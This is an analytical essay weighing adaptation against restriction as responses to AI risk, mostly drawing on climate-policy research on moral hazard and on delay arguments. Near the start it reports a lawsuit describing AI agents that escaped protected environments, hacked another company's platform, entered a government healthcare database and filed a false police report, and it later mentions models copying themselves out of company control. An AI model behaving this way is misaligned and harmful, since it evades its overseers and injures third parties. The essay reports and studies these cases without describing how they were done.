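Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the starkest case for stopping AI development in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. El Louadi's critical review, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), breaks their argument into three claims: AI that improves itself will set off an intelligence explosion, the explosion will produce a superintelligence, and the superintelligence will have goals that prove lethal to people. If all three are true, nobody would be left to adapt. The case for a total halt depends on all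 of them, though narrower limits might still make sense if one is false.

Other campaigners argue from incidents that have already happened. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an incident in July, when hundreds of AI agents escaped from protected environments at OpenAI, reached the internet and hacked another company's platform, which OpenAI noticed only days later. The plaintiffs add that developers were soon investigating thousands of similar events, including one in which an agent got into an Australian government healthcare database and another in which an agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

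The plaintiffs want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to bar AI from conducting or directing research into such systems on its own, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). Swenson's Associated Press report, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), quotes their objection that no other industry may treat its own unsafe products "as inevitable". This objection directly challenges the case for adaptation, which rests on the assumption that a capability will spread.

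The incidents can support either policy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defences against human hackers also work against AI systems that go wrong, and better security might have kept an agent out of the Australian database. The plaintiffs can reply that the agents had not been released to the public when they did their damage, so there was no adaptation buffer.

A halt would fail if it bound too few developers. The San Francisco suit names five developers, none of them Chinese, and President Trump favours rapid development to stay ahead of China. The Washington Free Beacon opinion piece *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that a treaty would not rein in AI, because one did not stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan think more highly of the nuclear precedent, because bombs require enriched uranium, which inspectors can look for, but they see no comparable bottleneck for AI.

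Toner's distinction supports the campaigners' case. A cap on the most capable systems applies to the frontier, where training currently takes clusters that may contain hundreds of thousands of advanced chips and are much easier to find than a gaming computer. She considers export controls on chips useless for keeping a fixed capability from terrorists but fairly realistic for limiting who can train frontier models. Many objections to nonproliferation are therefore weaker against a halt, at least until better algorithms let developers pass the frontier with far fewer chips.

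Several of the companies' chief executives have also supported slower development so that safety measures can catch up, Swenson reports. In September, users of AI products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", which the users consider an illegal restraint on competition, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The same four companies face a separate lawsuit for failing to stop development.

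### Doing both

Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to capability modification. This position is hard to refute because almost any evidence is compatible with some mixture of the two. The position would be wrong if the two policies interfered with each other.

Narayanan and Kapoor think restriction and adaptation sometimes conflict. Making powerful models widely available helps people defend against ordinary criminals but could release a system nobody can control. Concentrating AI in a few companies makes a superintelligence easier to monitor but gives those companies more power. They therefore doubt that a compromise between the two worldviews would work. But they also say most resilience measures help whichever worldview is right. A government can't both encourage and forbid the release of model weights, but it can license the largest training runs and also pay for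 early-warning systems.

### Is adaptation to AI taboo?

If AI policy had a taboo on adaptation like the one in climate politics, people would avoid the subject or attack others for raising it. A shortage of work on preparedness is weaker evidence of a taboo, since governments neglect many things that have broad support. Criticism of adaptation isn't enough to show a taboo if the critics explain why adaptation would fail against a particular danger.

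There are some hints of a taboo on arguing for adaptation to AI. Bernardi and colleagues felt the need to reassure readers that they were not playing down capability modification. The plaintiffs' complaint about inevitability resembles David Roberts' attack on climate adaptation as a "non-response", but they direct it at AI companies, not people who work on resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that restrictions are "morally satisfying" because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. The complaint that climate adaptation let polluters off had the same appeal. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that belief in superintelligence dominates discussion of AI, which could make adaptation look naive. But they are a party to that dispute, and a view can be popular without its rivals being taboo.

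The evidence on the other side is stronger, as many people openly recommend adapting to AI. In *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (2026), a survey of technology experts by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, the vast majority of respondents called for a highly coordinated effort to build resilience to AI. Even opponents have been polite. The journalist Derek Thompson called *AI as Normal Technology* one of the best and wisest pieces he had seen on AI, then asked what would follow if it were wrong and AI began to improve itself. His disagreement is about catastrophic risk, and it is much milder than Al Gore's description of climate adaptation as a kind of laziness.

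Toner suspects that some advocates of nonproliferation talk about terrorists because their real fear, an AI takeover, sounds "wacky". Bernardi and colleagues observe that policy for weaker AI systems already consists largely of adaptation. For example, the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, was followed by new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices swing too far. These curbs limited the damage trading programs could do without restricting the programs' abilities.

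Neglect is easier to document. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), Mengesha charts AI governance from the developer's laboratory to society at large. He finds plenty of work on testing models, restricting their use and auditing compliance, but little on crisis management or coordination between sectors. The chart reflects his reading of the literature, not a count of publications or spending, but his examples make the gap plausible. Leading developers have committed to withholding a model that lacks the required safeguards, but they have no shared plan for a model that copies itself out of a company's control and then fails to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it is.

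Mengesha attributes the gap in preparedness to incentives. Everybody benefits from preparedness, but the burden falls on the few organisations that must slow down or keep staff on standby. Companies also prefer vague plans, because a published plan limits what they can do later. He proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file what they would do in specified emergencies. He says that none of this weakens the case for prevention.

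Kapoor and Narayanan blame the US government's limited ability to get things done. Resilience requires legislation and funding from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict companies with an order. They point out that the federal government has taken no concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers. A taboo on adaptation can't explain that inaction.

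Jackson finds a further reason in the American and Chinese national AI strategies, which both include work on managing risk but don't treat it as an important source of national advantage. He attributes this partly to the idea that AI is a race with a finish line, which makes preparing for accidents look like lost time. He adds that people who fear for humanity's survival may find talk of national advantage misplaced.

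In 2007, Pielke and his colleagues could hope to help climate adaptation by challenging its bad reputation. AI adaptation has a much better reputation but still lacks someone to organise and pay for it.

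## Whether preparing for harm weakens the effort to prevent it

Al Gore's early objection to adaptation included a prediction that people who expect to cope with warming will do less to stop it. Climate writers call this the moral-hazard argument. It has four steps:

1. People learn about measures that protect them from the effects of warming.
2. They feel safer.
3. Because they feel safer, they give less support to emission cuts.
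4. Governments follow public opinion and cut emissions less.

*Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* (Carrico, Truelove and colleagues, 2015) sets out two hypotheses about how people react to news of adaptation. The risk compensation hypothesis supports the argument that preparing for harm weakens prevention, because it holds that a remedy that makes risky behaviour less harmful can lead people to do more of it. The risk salience hypothesis predicts that news of adaptation will instead strengthen support for prevention by reminding people of the danger. For example, a family that reads about a planned flood barrier might stop worrying about the sea, or it might learn that its street could flood.

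### A term borrowed from insurance

In insurance, moral hazard means that an insured person has less reason to prevent a loss. *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument* (Corner and Pidgeon, 2014) gives the example of a shop owner who takes less care over locking up at night because the insurer would pay for anything stolen.

A town that builds a sea wall, by contrast, pays for both the wall and any flood damage it fails to prevent. Its own emissions have almost no effect on its floods, so it would have little selfish reason to cut them even without the wall. The wall might still weaken residents' support for national or global emissions cuts, but that effect is more political than financial.

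*Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) describes how the legal scholar Albert Lin tried to fit geoengineering to the insurance model, with a government that researches geoengineering as the insurer and the public as the insured. But if the technology failed, the public, not the government, would suffer the damage. *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement* (Merk and Wagner, 2024) calls "moral hazard" a misnomer here and suggests "risk compensation" instead. The insurance meaning fits best where one party takes the risk and another bears the loss, for instance when a government always rebuilds houses on a flood plain, or when an AI company releases a model that criminals then use against hospitals.

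### Experiments on adaptation

Evans, Milfont and Lawrence (2014), in *Considering local adaptation increases willingness to mitigate*, found that people who had considered adaptation in their own area were more willing to reduce their emissions than people who had not, whether or not they believed climate change was real. But Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025), in *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, say that the adaptation group had answered questions about sea-level rise as well as about measures against it. Thinking about sea-level rise may have influenced them more than thinking about protection against it.

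Carrico and colleagues gave participants a news article about an irrigation technology. Different versions presented it as a way to improve efficiency, reduce emissions, or protect against drought. Political moderates who read the drought version rated climate change a higher priority, and were more supportive of a subsidy for the technology, than moderates who read the other versions. But the article had recommended the technology, so support for the subsidy is not quite the same as support for emission cuts. The effect also did not appear in a second experiment. In reviewing earlier work, Byfuglien and colleagues report the increase in support but not the failed replication.

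Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash (2018), in *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship*, showed 2,000 Americans a newspaper-style article and then asked them about a higher petrol tax. The control group's article warned only that failing to slow climate change could bring on an "environmental catastrophe". The other groups read about costs of adapting, such as higher electricity bills as extreme weather strained the grid. These groups supported the tax slightly more, and the increase was larger when the article gave a specific figure ($500 a year on a household's electricity bill, according to the researchers' piece in The Conversation). The experiment suggests that a specific cost persuades people better than a vague warning of catastrophe, but it hardly tests moral hazard, because reading about higher bills gives people no reason to feel safer.

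Urban and colleagues ran five experiments in four countries in 2021. As Byfuglien and colleagues summarise them, thinking about adaptation first made people view mitigation more favourably in two of the five. Thinking about mitigation first had no effect on their views of adaptation.

Byfuglien and colleagues went further than these studies by checking what people did afterwards. In early 2023 they recruited 513 Norwegian farmers, mostly vegetable and potato growers, for a survey about cover crops. Farmers plant these alongside or after the main crop, and they reduce soil erosion and store carbon. One group watched a 90-second animated video about how cover crops could reduce farming's contribution to climate change. Another group's video explained how cover crops could protect the farmer's own land from the effects of climate change. A control group saw no video. The farmers then rated their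 support for a national agreement to cut emissions from agriculture.

In the adaptation group, 75% favoured the agreement, compared with 66% in the mitigation group and 54% in the control group. Only the difference between the adaptation and control groups was statistically significant, so the study does not show that the adaptation video worked better than the mitigation video. The adaptation video also raised concern about local effects of climate change, as risk salience predicts. Most of the gain in support came from farmers who already leaned towards the policy, and those strongly opposed did not change their position.

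The short video evidently had some influence on what farmers said about national policy a few minutes later, but the researchers detected no effect on their behaviour. That autumn, the farmers could apply for a subsidy that refunded much of the cost of planting cover crops. About 16% of each group applied, although 49% of the whole sample had said they intended to.

Because cover crops serve both purposes, even a rise in planting would not have shown which purpose persuaded people. Herziger, Guerriero and Levontin (2026) tested ten behaviours that also serve both. In two online studies with 1,474 participants in total, they described the same behaviours as either mitigation or adaptation, and the description made no significant difference to people's willingness to adopt them. In one of the studies, mentioning either goal made people less willing than mentioning no goal, mainly among conservatives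 and homeowners. For some audiences, whether climate change is mentioned at all may matter more than whether the stated goal is to prevent it or prepare for it.

None of these experiments found that hearing about adaptation reduced support for emission cuts. The evidence that it increased support is weaker, because the increases were small or appeared only in some groups. Risk compensation would also rarely show up in such studies, because it depends on people feeling reassured, and most of these texts described a threat followed by a partial remedy. The Norwegian farmers became more worried. A text that convinced people they would be safe might have a different effect.

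### Surveys of the public

In surveys, the same people tend to favour both mitigation and adaptation. Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2015), in *Hand in Hand*, questioned 616 people in the UK and 309 in Switzerland and found that willingness to cut emissions was strongly associated with willingness to prepare for the effects of climate change. People who thought climate change was real and dangerous supported both. Neither sample was representative. The British participants were recruited mainly through advertisements on newspaper websites, and the Swiss ones had taken part in an earlier project on environmental attitudes.

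*Public support for climate mitigation and adaptation policies across Europe* (Sanford, Mlakar and colleagues, 2026) also found support for both, using representative surveys of 27,910 people in nine countries. Support for adaptation depended mainly on whether people thought a measure would work, while support for mitigation depended more on its costs and on party politics.

These surveys show that the public isn't divided into supporters of mitigation and supporters of adaptation, but they can't rule out moral hazard, in which hearing about protection weakens a person's support for prevention. Someone very worried about the climate might strongly support both policies and still support emission cuts a little less once a sea wall is built. The European results also give some reason for caution, because people who dislike mitigation for its cost might welcome anything that looks like a cheaper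 alternative.

### Geoengineering as a harder test

Solar geoengineering seems more likely than a sea wall to weaken support for emission cuts. A wall leaves most of the climate problem in place, but a technology that cools the planet could look like a replacement for those cuts. However, geoengineering also sounds dangerous, which could make people keener to cut emissions so that nobody has to use it.

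Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo tested this with 2,284 Americans in 2022. Some read about climate change and solar geoengineering, some about climate change and ordinary emission cuts, and some about racism. Everyone also read about abortion and gene editing, to disguise the study's purpose. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts, and could give the money to a climate charity, one of two other charities or none. The researchers also recorded who clicked on a climate petition.

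| | Read about racism | Read about emission cuts | Read about geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to the climate charity | 14.8% | 14.3% | 15.4% |
| Clicked on the climate petition | 15.8% | 16.2% | 15.3% |
| Support for a carbon tax, out of 5 | 3.80 | 3.81 | 3.71 |

None of the differences between the geoengineering group and the racism group was statistically significant. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also tested whether any effect was small, and ruled out a change of more than five percentage points in the share of people who gave to the climate charity. But only about 15% gave, so a fall of three points, which the tests did not rule out, would mean losing a fifth of the donors. The study is good evidence against a large moral hazard effect from reading a short, neutral text, but a modest one remains possible.

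Merk and Wagner had a much larger sample of about 340,000 Facebook users, who saw advertisements from a large American environmental organisation. In 2018 some of the advertisements mentioned solar geoengineering and others did not. The researchers counted how many people "liked" the organisation's page. Mentioning geoengineering made little difference, except in a combative version that called it "Big Oil's latest excuse". In 2019 they tested new messages, and asked some users to sign up for a newsletter instead. These are the shares who signed up:

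| Message | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut emissions | 2.06% | 1.34% | 0.75% |
| Don't let carbon removal distract from cuts | 1.32% | 0.57% | 0.53% |
| Carbon removal helps without cuts | 1.17% | 0.64% | 0.53% |
| Don't let solar geoengineering distract from cuts | 0.89% | 0.86% | 0.51% |
| Solar geoengineering helps without cuts | 1.25% | 0.90% | 0.65% |

Among liberals, every message about geoengineering or carbon removal did clearly worse than the plain message about emissions. Moderates reacted similarly, most clearly to carbon removal. The drops among conservatives were smaller and could be due to chance. The title's "little effect" therefore describes the results for likes much better than the newsletter results.

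It's hard to say what the drop means. Merk and Wagner expected that if geoengineering were drawing people away from emission cuts, people would respond more to the messages that offered it as a substitute. Liberals responded less, which the researchers also count as crowding out. The messages that warned against distraction are more informative because, like the plain message, they asked for help with reducing emissions. But they were also longer and opened with a technology that most readers would not have known. When the same messages asked for a like instead of an email address, the warning about solar geoengineering did better than the plain message among moderates (3.56% against 2.55%).

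Other experiments on geoengineering have produced conflicting results. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo mention a 2019 study by Raimi and colleagues in which reading about geoengineering lowered Americans' support for mitigation, and the size of the drop depended on how the text described the technology. Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) found that reading about it made Americans more likely to support a carbon tax. Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, used a text that covered both risks and benefits, and found no significant effect on average. These results suggest that describing geoengineering as a complete solution is more likely to weaken support for mitigation than describing it with its limits. Advocates of adaptation could likewise explain the limits of measures such as sea walls.

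### When private protection is cheap

Laboratory games give more support to the moral-hazard argument. In *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality*, Gross, Veistola and colleagues (2020) put people in groups of four and gave them a problem much like that of a village facing a rising sea. The players, who had 90 units each on average, could together pay 180 units for a dam around the village, or each could pay for a dam around their own house. Anyone left unprotected lost whatever they had not spent.

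When private dams were impossible, 78% of the groups built the shared one. As private dams became cheaper, fewer groups cooperated. At the lowest price, 45 units, none of the groups whose members had equal resources built the shared dam, and 93% of those members protected themselves.

That collapse didn't make protection more expensive for the players in those groups, because a private dam and a quarter of the shared dam both cost 45 units. The harm came in groups where two players had 120 units each and the other two had 60. The richer players could afford a private dam at prices the poorer ones couldn't, and they often contributed nothing to the shared one. The poorer players put more of their resources into it and ran the highest risk of losing everything. Even at the lowest price, 26% of the unequal groups still built the shared dam, partly because some richer players cared about the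 others.

Both kinds of dam are adaptation, so the game does not directly compare adaptation with mitigation. But emission cuts resemble the shared dam because they also protect people who did not pay for them. The game suggests how adaptation could weaken mitigation without making anyone complacent. A rich country might fully understand the danger, build its own defences, and then see less reason to pay for a global effort.

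*Climate Change in a Public Goods Game* comes closer to the real choice because players could invest in mitigation, which helped the whole group, or in adaptation, which helped only themselves. Players who faced a severe disaster invested about as much in mitigation as those who faced a milder one, and trust had an important influence on cooperation. However, both versions of the game included adaptation, so the comparison doesn't show whether players would have invested more in mitigation if adaptation had not been an option.

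### From opinions to policy

Most of this evidence is about what members of the public think shortly after reading or watching something, but the last step of the moral-hazard argument is about governments. Corner and Pidgeon usefully distinguish between people reducing their own efforts, people expecting others to reduce theirs, and politicians moving money and attention away from existing climate policies.

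Corner and Pidgeon gave 610 British adults a factsheet on geoengineering that ended with a quotation from an invented scientist. Participants found the scientist more convincing when he warned that geoengineering would become an excuse to avoid cutting emissions than when he welcomed it as a way to keep driving and flying. Those sceptical about climate change were more likely to say that geoengineering would make them less inclined to change their own behaviour, but many of them may have had little inclination to change it anyway. Participants also judged whether politicians would neglect other climate policies, but their answers show only what the public expects of politicians.

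A finance ministry can move money from railways to flood banks without any change in public opinion. An oil company can cite adaptation as a reason for delay even if no voter finds it reassuring. Merk and Wagner acknowledge that any crowding out may depend more on vested interests, and on what policymakers believe about public opinion, than on the reactions experiments measure.

Those beliefs can be wrong. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe a 2022 game by Andrews and colleagues in which some participants played citizens facing a climate disaster and others played policymakers. The citizens showed no moral hazard, but the policymakers expected it to some extent. A real official with the same expectation might withhold useful protection, or information about it, to prevent a reaction that would not have happened.

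Experiments also test the effect of information about protection, and reading about a levee for two minutes is unlikely to affect people the way living behind one for thirty years without a flood would. Historical evidence can't easily solve this problem. Governments gave adaptation a much larger place in climate policy between 2007 and 2015, but nobody can observe how far they would have cut emissions otherwise. Corner and Pidgeon cite the philosopher Benjamin Hale, who objects to moral-hazard arguments about geoengineering because they rely on this kind of unobservable alternative. His objection applies equally to the claim that adaptation did no harm.

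### What the argument would mean for AI

All these experiments are about climate change, so applying them to AI takes some inference. The inference is strongest for the public's reactions. Suppose voters learn that their government is improving disease monitoring and helping hospitals defend themselves against AI-assisted hacking. Risk compensation predicts that they will care less about restricting dangerous models, while risk salience predicts that these preparations will make them more aware of the danger. If people react as they did in the climate experiments, the effect on support for restrictions will be small and could go either way.

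The climate results may not apply to AI, partly because many people have held firm opinions on climate change for years. Opinions on AI policy may be less settled, so new information could change them more. Researchers could test this by adapting Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's design. One group would read about AI-assisted hacking and the defences against it, a second about the hacking and proposals to restrict the AI models used for it, and a third about something unrelated. Everyone would then have the chance to donate to an organisation that campaigns for limits on AI.

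The climate experiments offer much less guidance about legislators. A legislature has limited time, and members who have passed a bill on early-warning systems may feel that they have dealt with AI for the year. Byfuglien and colleagues mention a similar tendency in individuals, single-action bias, where people take one step against a risk and then neglect others that would help more. But hearings on preparedness could also show legislators how exposed hospitals and power grids are, and so lead to restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan complained that the US government had taken no concrete action even on measures both camps support. Their complaint points to a different problem, in which neither policy gets far enough to displace the other.

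Moral hazard in the insurance sense applies most closely to AI developers, because they decide whether to release a model and other people suffer much of the damage. In an invented example, a company could earn $40 million by releasing a model early, but criminals would use it to do $200 million of damage. Lawsuits and lost customers would cost the company a quarter of that, or $50 million, so it waits until the model is safer. Then banks and hospitals improve their security, which halves the potential damage to $100 million. The company's share falls to $25 million, so early release becomes profitable. Although the defences work, society suffers $100 million of damage that the company would otherwise have prevented by waiting.

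Preparing for harm could also weaken prevention through developers' promises to withhold models that lack the required safeguards. If a company decides what to require by estimating how much harm the model could do, better defences elsewhere will let it require less. That may be reasonable, since one purpose of adaptation is to let people use AI more freely. It becomes a problem when the company overestimates the defences or counts on ones that hospitals have planned but not yet paid for.

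How serious this is depends on whether one company's restraint achieves anything. If a rival would release an equivalent model a few weeks later, the criminals get their tool anyway, and the defences reduce the damage from $200 million to $100 million. Helen Toner assumes something close to this in her case for adaptation, though over a longer period. If the capability would stay with one company for years, its caution, and anything that preserves it, is worth much more. In this example, a rule that made the company pay for all the damage would preserve that caution, because early release would then cost it $100 million even with the defences.

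## Adaptation as an argument for delay

Campaigners complain that some people who recommend adaptation have little interest in it and bring it up only to postpone emission cuts. This complaint is separate from the moral-hazard argument, which is about the people who hear about adaptation. It is hard to prove, because someone who sincerely thinks sea walls are a better use of money than wind farms may use the same words as an oil lobbyist who wants to stop a climate bill. Outsiders can still look for evidence of motive in what a speaker does.

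| Question | Suggests a sincere priority | Suggests delay |
|---|---|---|
| Does the speaker fund adaptation? | Spends money on it or votes for the spending | Praises it but leaves the bill to others, or cuts its budget |
| Does the speaker accept any mitigation? | Supports at least one measure that could realistically pass | Objects to every measure, or supports only hopeless ones |
| Does the reasoning stay the same when costs change? | Wants more emission cuts once they become cheaper | Finds a new objection |
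| Does the speaker gain from delay? | Has little to lose from emission cuts | Sells fossil fuels, or relies on people who do |

Suppose a senator opposes a wind farm because its electricity would cost $90 a megawatt-hour, while gas power costs $60. If the price of wind power then falls to $50, a senator who was really concerned about price will drop the objection, while one who starts complaining about the view probably had another reason all along.

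A financial interest is the weakest evidence in the table. An oil company can be right about how high a flood bank should be, so its interest is only a reason to check its figures.

### The 1983 National Academy report

In October 1983 the US National Academy of Sciences published the report *Changing Climate*, which expressed deep concern about warming but recommended no immediate change in energy policy. Congress had requested it in 1980, when President Carter planned to make liquid fuel from coal and shale oil. William Nierenberg, a physicist who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, chaired the committee that wrote it.

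The historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued in 2008 that Nierenberg had altered the report's summary for political reasons. In their account, he played down the worries of the committee's physical scientists and relied on its two economists, because he believed people would easily adapt.

Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel (2010) disputed this in *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy*, using the committee's minutes and letters. Two of the three are William Nierenberg's children, so they had an interest in his reputation, but other historians can check the documents they cite. Congress had asked about economic and social effects, which explains why the committee included economists. Jesse Ausubel, who worked with the committee, wrote the 90-page synthesis with some editing by William Nierenberg, and the members met for two days to review it. Minutes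 from 1982 record the group agreeing that "talk about mitigation is premature".

Physical scientists also provided much of the reassurance. The oceanographer Roger Revelle expected the sea to rise about 70 centimetres in a century, compared with 144 to 217 centimetres in earlier studies. He told a workshop that people could "no doubt adapt" if the West Antarctic ice sheet took several hundred years to disintegrate, but that a large rise within a century could be a real problem.

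The reply also challenges the evidence about Nierenberg's views. Oreskes and her colleagues had quoted him as writing that carbon dioxide was "not particularly different" from other disturbances people had dealt with. He wrote this in a memo about the difficulty of forecasting the climate, not about the consequences of warming. In the report's preface, he listed carbon dioxide among problems too important to ignore "until the fog lifts".

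A more alarming forecast led to the same advice. Two days before *Changing Climate* appeared, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a report predicting more than 5°C of warming by 2100. According to the report, even a ban on coal and shale oil starting in 2000 would only reduce the warming from 5°C to 3.5°C. The report considered the ban politically and economically infeasible and recommended more research on adapting.

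The reply does not show how outside reviewers' criticism changed the text, however, because the exact draft sent to them could not be found. One reviewer, the nuclear power advocate Alvin Weinberg, complained that the draft gave the impression of "let's cool it", with farmers and irrigation managers left to deal with the problem. But another reviewer wanted the synthesis to do more to counter extreme predictions, and most reviewers found it well balanced.

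The funding question doesn't apply to an advisory committee, which has no budget for sea walls. The committee did accept some mitigation, recommending research on alternative fuels and suggesting that greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide might be an easier place to start. Its members had no obvious stake in delay. *Raising the Alarm* (Henderson, 2014) describes a group of elite American scientists in the early 1970s who sought a middle ground between opposing views of environmental threats, and the committee's caution fits that outlook.

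The committee probably was sincere in judging emission cuts premature, and Reagan administration officials then cited *Changing Climate* to argue that the EPA had exaggerated. Oreskes' suspicion is understandable, because in 1984 Nierenberg helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, which later disputed mainstream climate science for years. But that is evidence about him, and a dozen other people worked on the report's chapters.

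### Rex Tillerson's engineering problem

Rex Tillerson had much more to gain from delay. In June 2012, when he was chief executive of ExxonMobil, he spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. An audience member asked what he would do about the warming that would result from burning the reserves he had described. According to the council's transcript, Tillerson agreed that carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet but said models could not predict by how much. He said of warming's effects on farming, "It's an engineering problem, and it has engineering solutions," and he wanted governments to spend more effort on adaptation.

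Press accounts made Tillerson sound more dismissive than he was. E&E News' *For Tillerson, climate change is an 'engineering problem'* reports that he said no when asked whether climate change was the greatest challenge of his generation. In the transcript, he then calls it "a great challenge" but puts poverty first, because billions of people lack reliable electricity or clean cooking fuel. That is a serious argument for giving poor people more energy, even if the quickest source in some places may be a fossil fuel, but a much weaker argument against emission cuts in rich countries.

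His reasoning about uncertainty was worse. He said forecasts of sea-level rise were "all over the map", then asked what people would want to do about a rise of four or six inches (10 to 15 centimetres). Even the cautious committee of 1983 had expected 70 centimetres in a century. If the models are too poor to show that warming will be disastrous, they can't show that it will be manageable either. A town that doesn't know how far the sea will rise has reason both to build a higher wall and to want the rise limited.

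Tillerson did accept some mitigation. In a 2009 speech quoted by Fortune (2017), he called a carbon tax more direct, transparent and effective than a market in emission permits. In 2012 he supported energy efficiency, though he disliked mandates. According to Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate myths, ExxonMobil under his leadership pledged in 2008 to cut funding to several groups that denied climate change, but kept funding some contrarians.

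A carbon tax had little chance of passing Congress, however, so supporting one carried little risk. In 2021 Greenpeace's investigative unit published a secretly recorded interview in which Keith McCoy, an ExxonMobil lobbyist, said that such a tax was not going to happen and that supporting it gave the company a talking point. Darren Woods, by then ExxonMobil's chief executive, disowned the remarks. ExxonMobil had also pledged $1 million in 2018 to a campaign for a carbon tax, which is more than talk but a tiny sum for a company of its size. McCoy spoke more than four years after Tillerson left, so the recording is better evidence about the company than about him.

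Tillerson's answer on adaptation didn't say who would pay for it. The journalist Steve Coll, who had just published a book about ExxonMobil, objected in the Press Herald that adapting could cost far more than cutting emissions. Five years later, Tillerson's position had hardly changed. He still called the ability to predict warming's effects "very limited" at his Senate hearing to become secretary of state, according to the World Resources Institute's *Tillerson’s Hearing Fails to Assure the American Public on Climate Change*. Solar panels had become much cheaper in the meantime, but the price of clean power had never been his main objection, so his unchanged position is weak evidence against his sincerity. He may have believed everything he said, but he recommended a policy whose costs would fall mostly on other people and whose alternative would have reduced his company's sales.

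### Bjørn Lomborg's cost-benefit case

Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish political scientist who runs the Copenhagen Consensus Center think tank, has made the most systematic case for putting other priorities ahead of rapid emission cuts. In books from *The Skeptical Environmentalist* (2001) to *False Alarm* (2020), he accepts that people are warming the planet but argues that fast, deep cuts cost more than the damage they prevent. He would rather spend money on research into cheap clean energy, on adaptation, and on problems such as malnutrition and infectious disease. He also supports a modest carbon tax.

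Critics mostly dispute the figures. The economist Joseph Stiglitz, reviewing *False Alarm* in the *New York Times*, argued that Lomborg understated the damage from warming and gave too little weight to the risk of extreme outcomes. If Stiglitz is right, Lomborg's own method would support much larger emission cuts.

In 2003 the Danish Committees on Scientific Dishonesty ruled that Lomborg's *The Skeptical Environmentalist* was objectively dishonest. Although the committees had the whole book and the power to investigate, they did not establish that he had misled readers deliberately or through gross negligence. The science ministry overturned the ruling later that year, partly because the committees had not properly documented the book's errors.

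Lomborg supports forms of mitigation that some governments have adopted. In 2010 he called for spending $100 billion a year on climate change, which newspapers reported as a U-turn, though he denied having changed his mind. Falling prices for solar panels and batteries are a harder test of his position because, by his own reasoning, they should make him favour faster deployment. He has generally replied that the quoted prices leave out the cost of backup power for dark or windless days. That reply is still an argument about cost, which engineers can check, rather than a switch to an unrelated objection.

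People who sell oil can quote Lomborg, although he doesn't sell it himself. He also supports clean-energy research and flood defences, so a politician who cites him against an emissions law and then votes against both is using only part of his argument.

### The Energy Department's 2025 report

In July 2025 the US Energy Department published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*. Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose its five authors, John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer, all known for doubting mainstream climate projections. They concluded that warming might do less economic damage than commonly believed and that aggressive mitigation could do more harm than good. Adaptation is a secondary part of their argument. For example, they note that air conditioning protects people from heat and requires affordable energy.

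More than 85 scientists, led by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, responded with a review of over 400 pages. They found that the report used evidence selectively and misrepresented research, and judged it unfit for making policy. In September the National Academies, the successor to the body that produced *Changing Climate*, concluded that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was beyond scientific dispute.

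The five authors don't control any adaptation budget, and most had expressed similar doubts for many years, so they probably believed what they wrote. That doesn't make the report more accurate. The government's record, however, suggests that it used adaptation more as an argument against emission cuts than as a policy it wanted. The EPA cited the report in proposing to revoke its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for federal limits on vehicle emissions. But in April 2025 FEMA, the government's disaster agency, had cancelled a large grant programme that helped towns prepare for floods and storms. A federal judge ruled the cancellation unlawful that December. Wright had also previously run a company that provides fracking services to oil and gas producers.

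### How common the argument is

These cases are prominent, but they don't show how often people use adaptation as a reason for delay. Two studies classify such arguments more broadly. In *Discourses of climate delay* (2020), Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues identified twelve arguments people use to justify doing little about climate change while accepting that it is happening. They began with a list drawn from their own expertise, then refined it using testimony to the Massachusetts legislature from 2013 to 2018 and media coverage from four countries.

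| Question the speaker answers with "no" | Arguments |
|---|---|
| Is it our responsibility to act? | Individuals should change their own habits; other countries emit more; others would take advantage of our cuts |
| Are transformative changes necessary? | New technology will solve it; fossil fuels are part of the solution; we are already leading the way; voluntary measures are enough |
| Is mitigation desirable, given the costs? | It burdens the poor; it threatens living standards; policies must wait until they are perfect and everyone accepts them |
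| Is mitigation still possible? | Society can't change that much; catastrophe is already certain |

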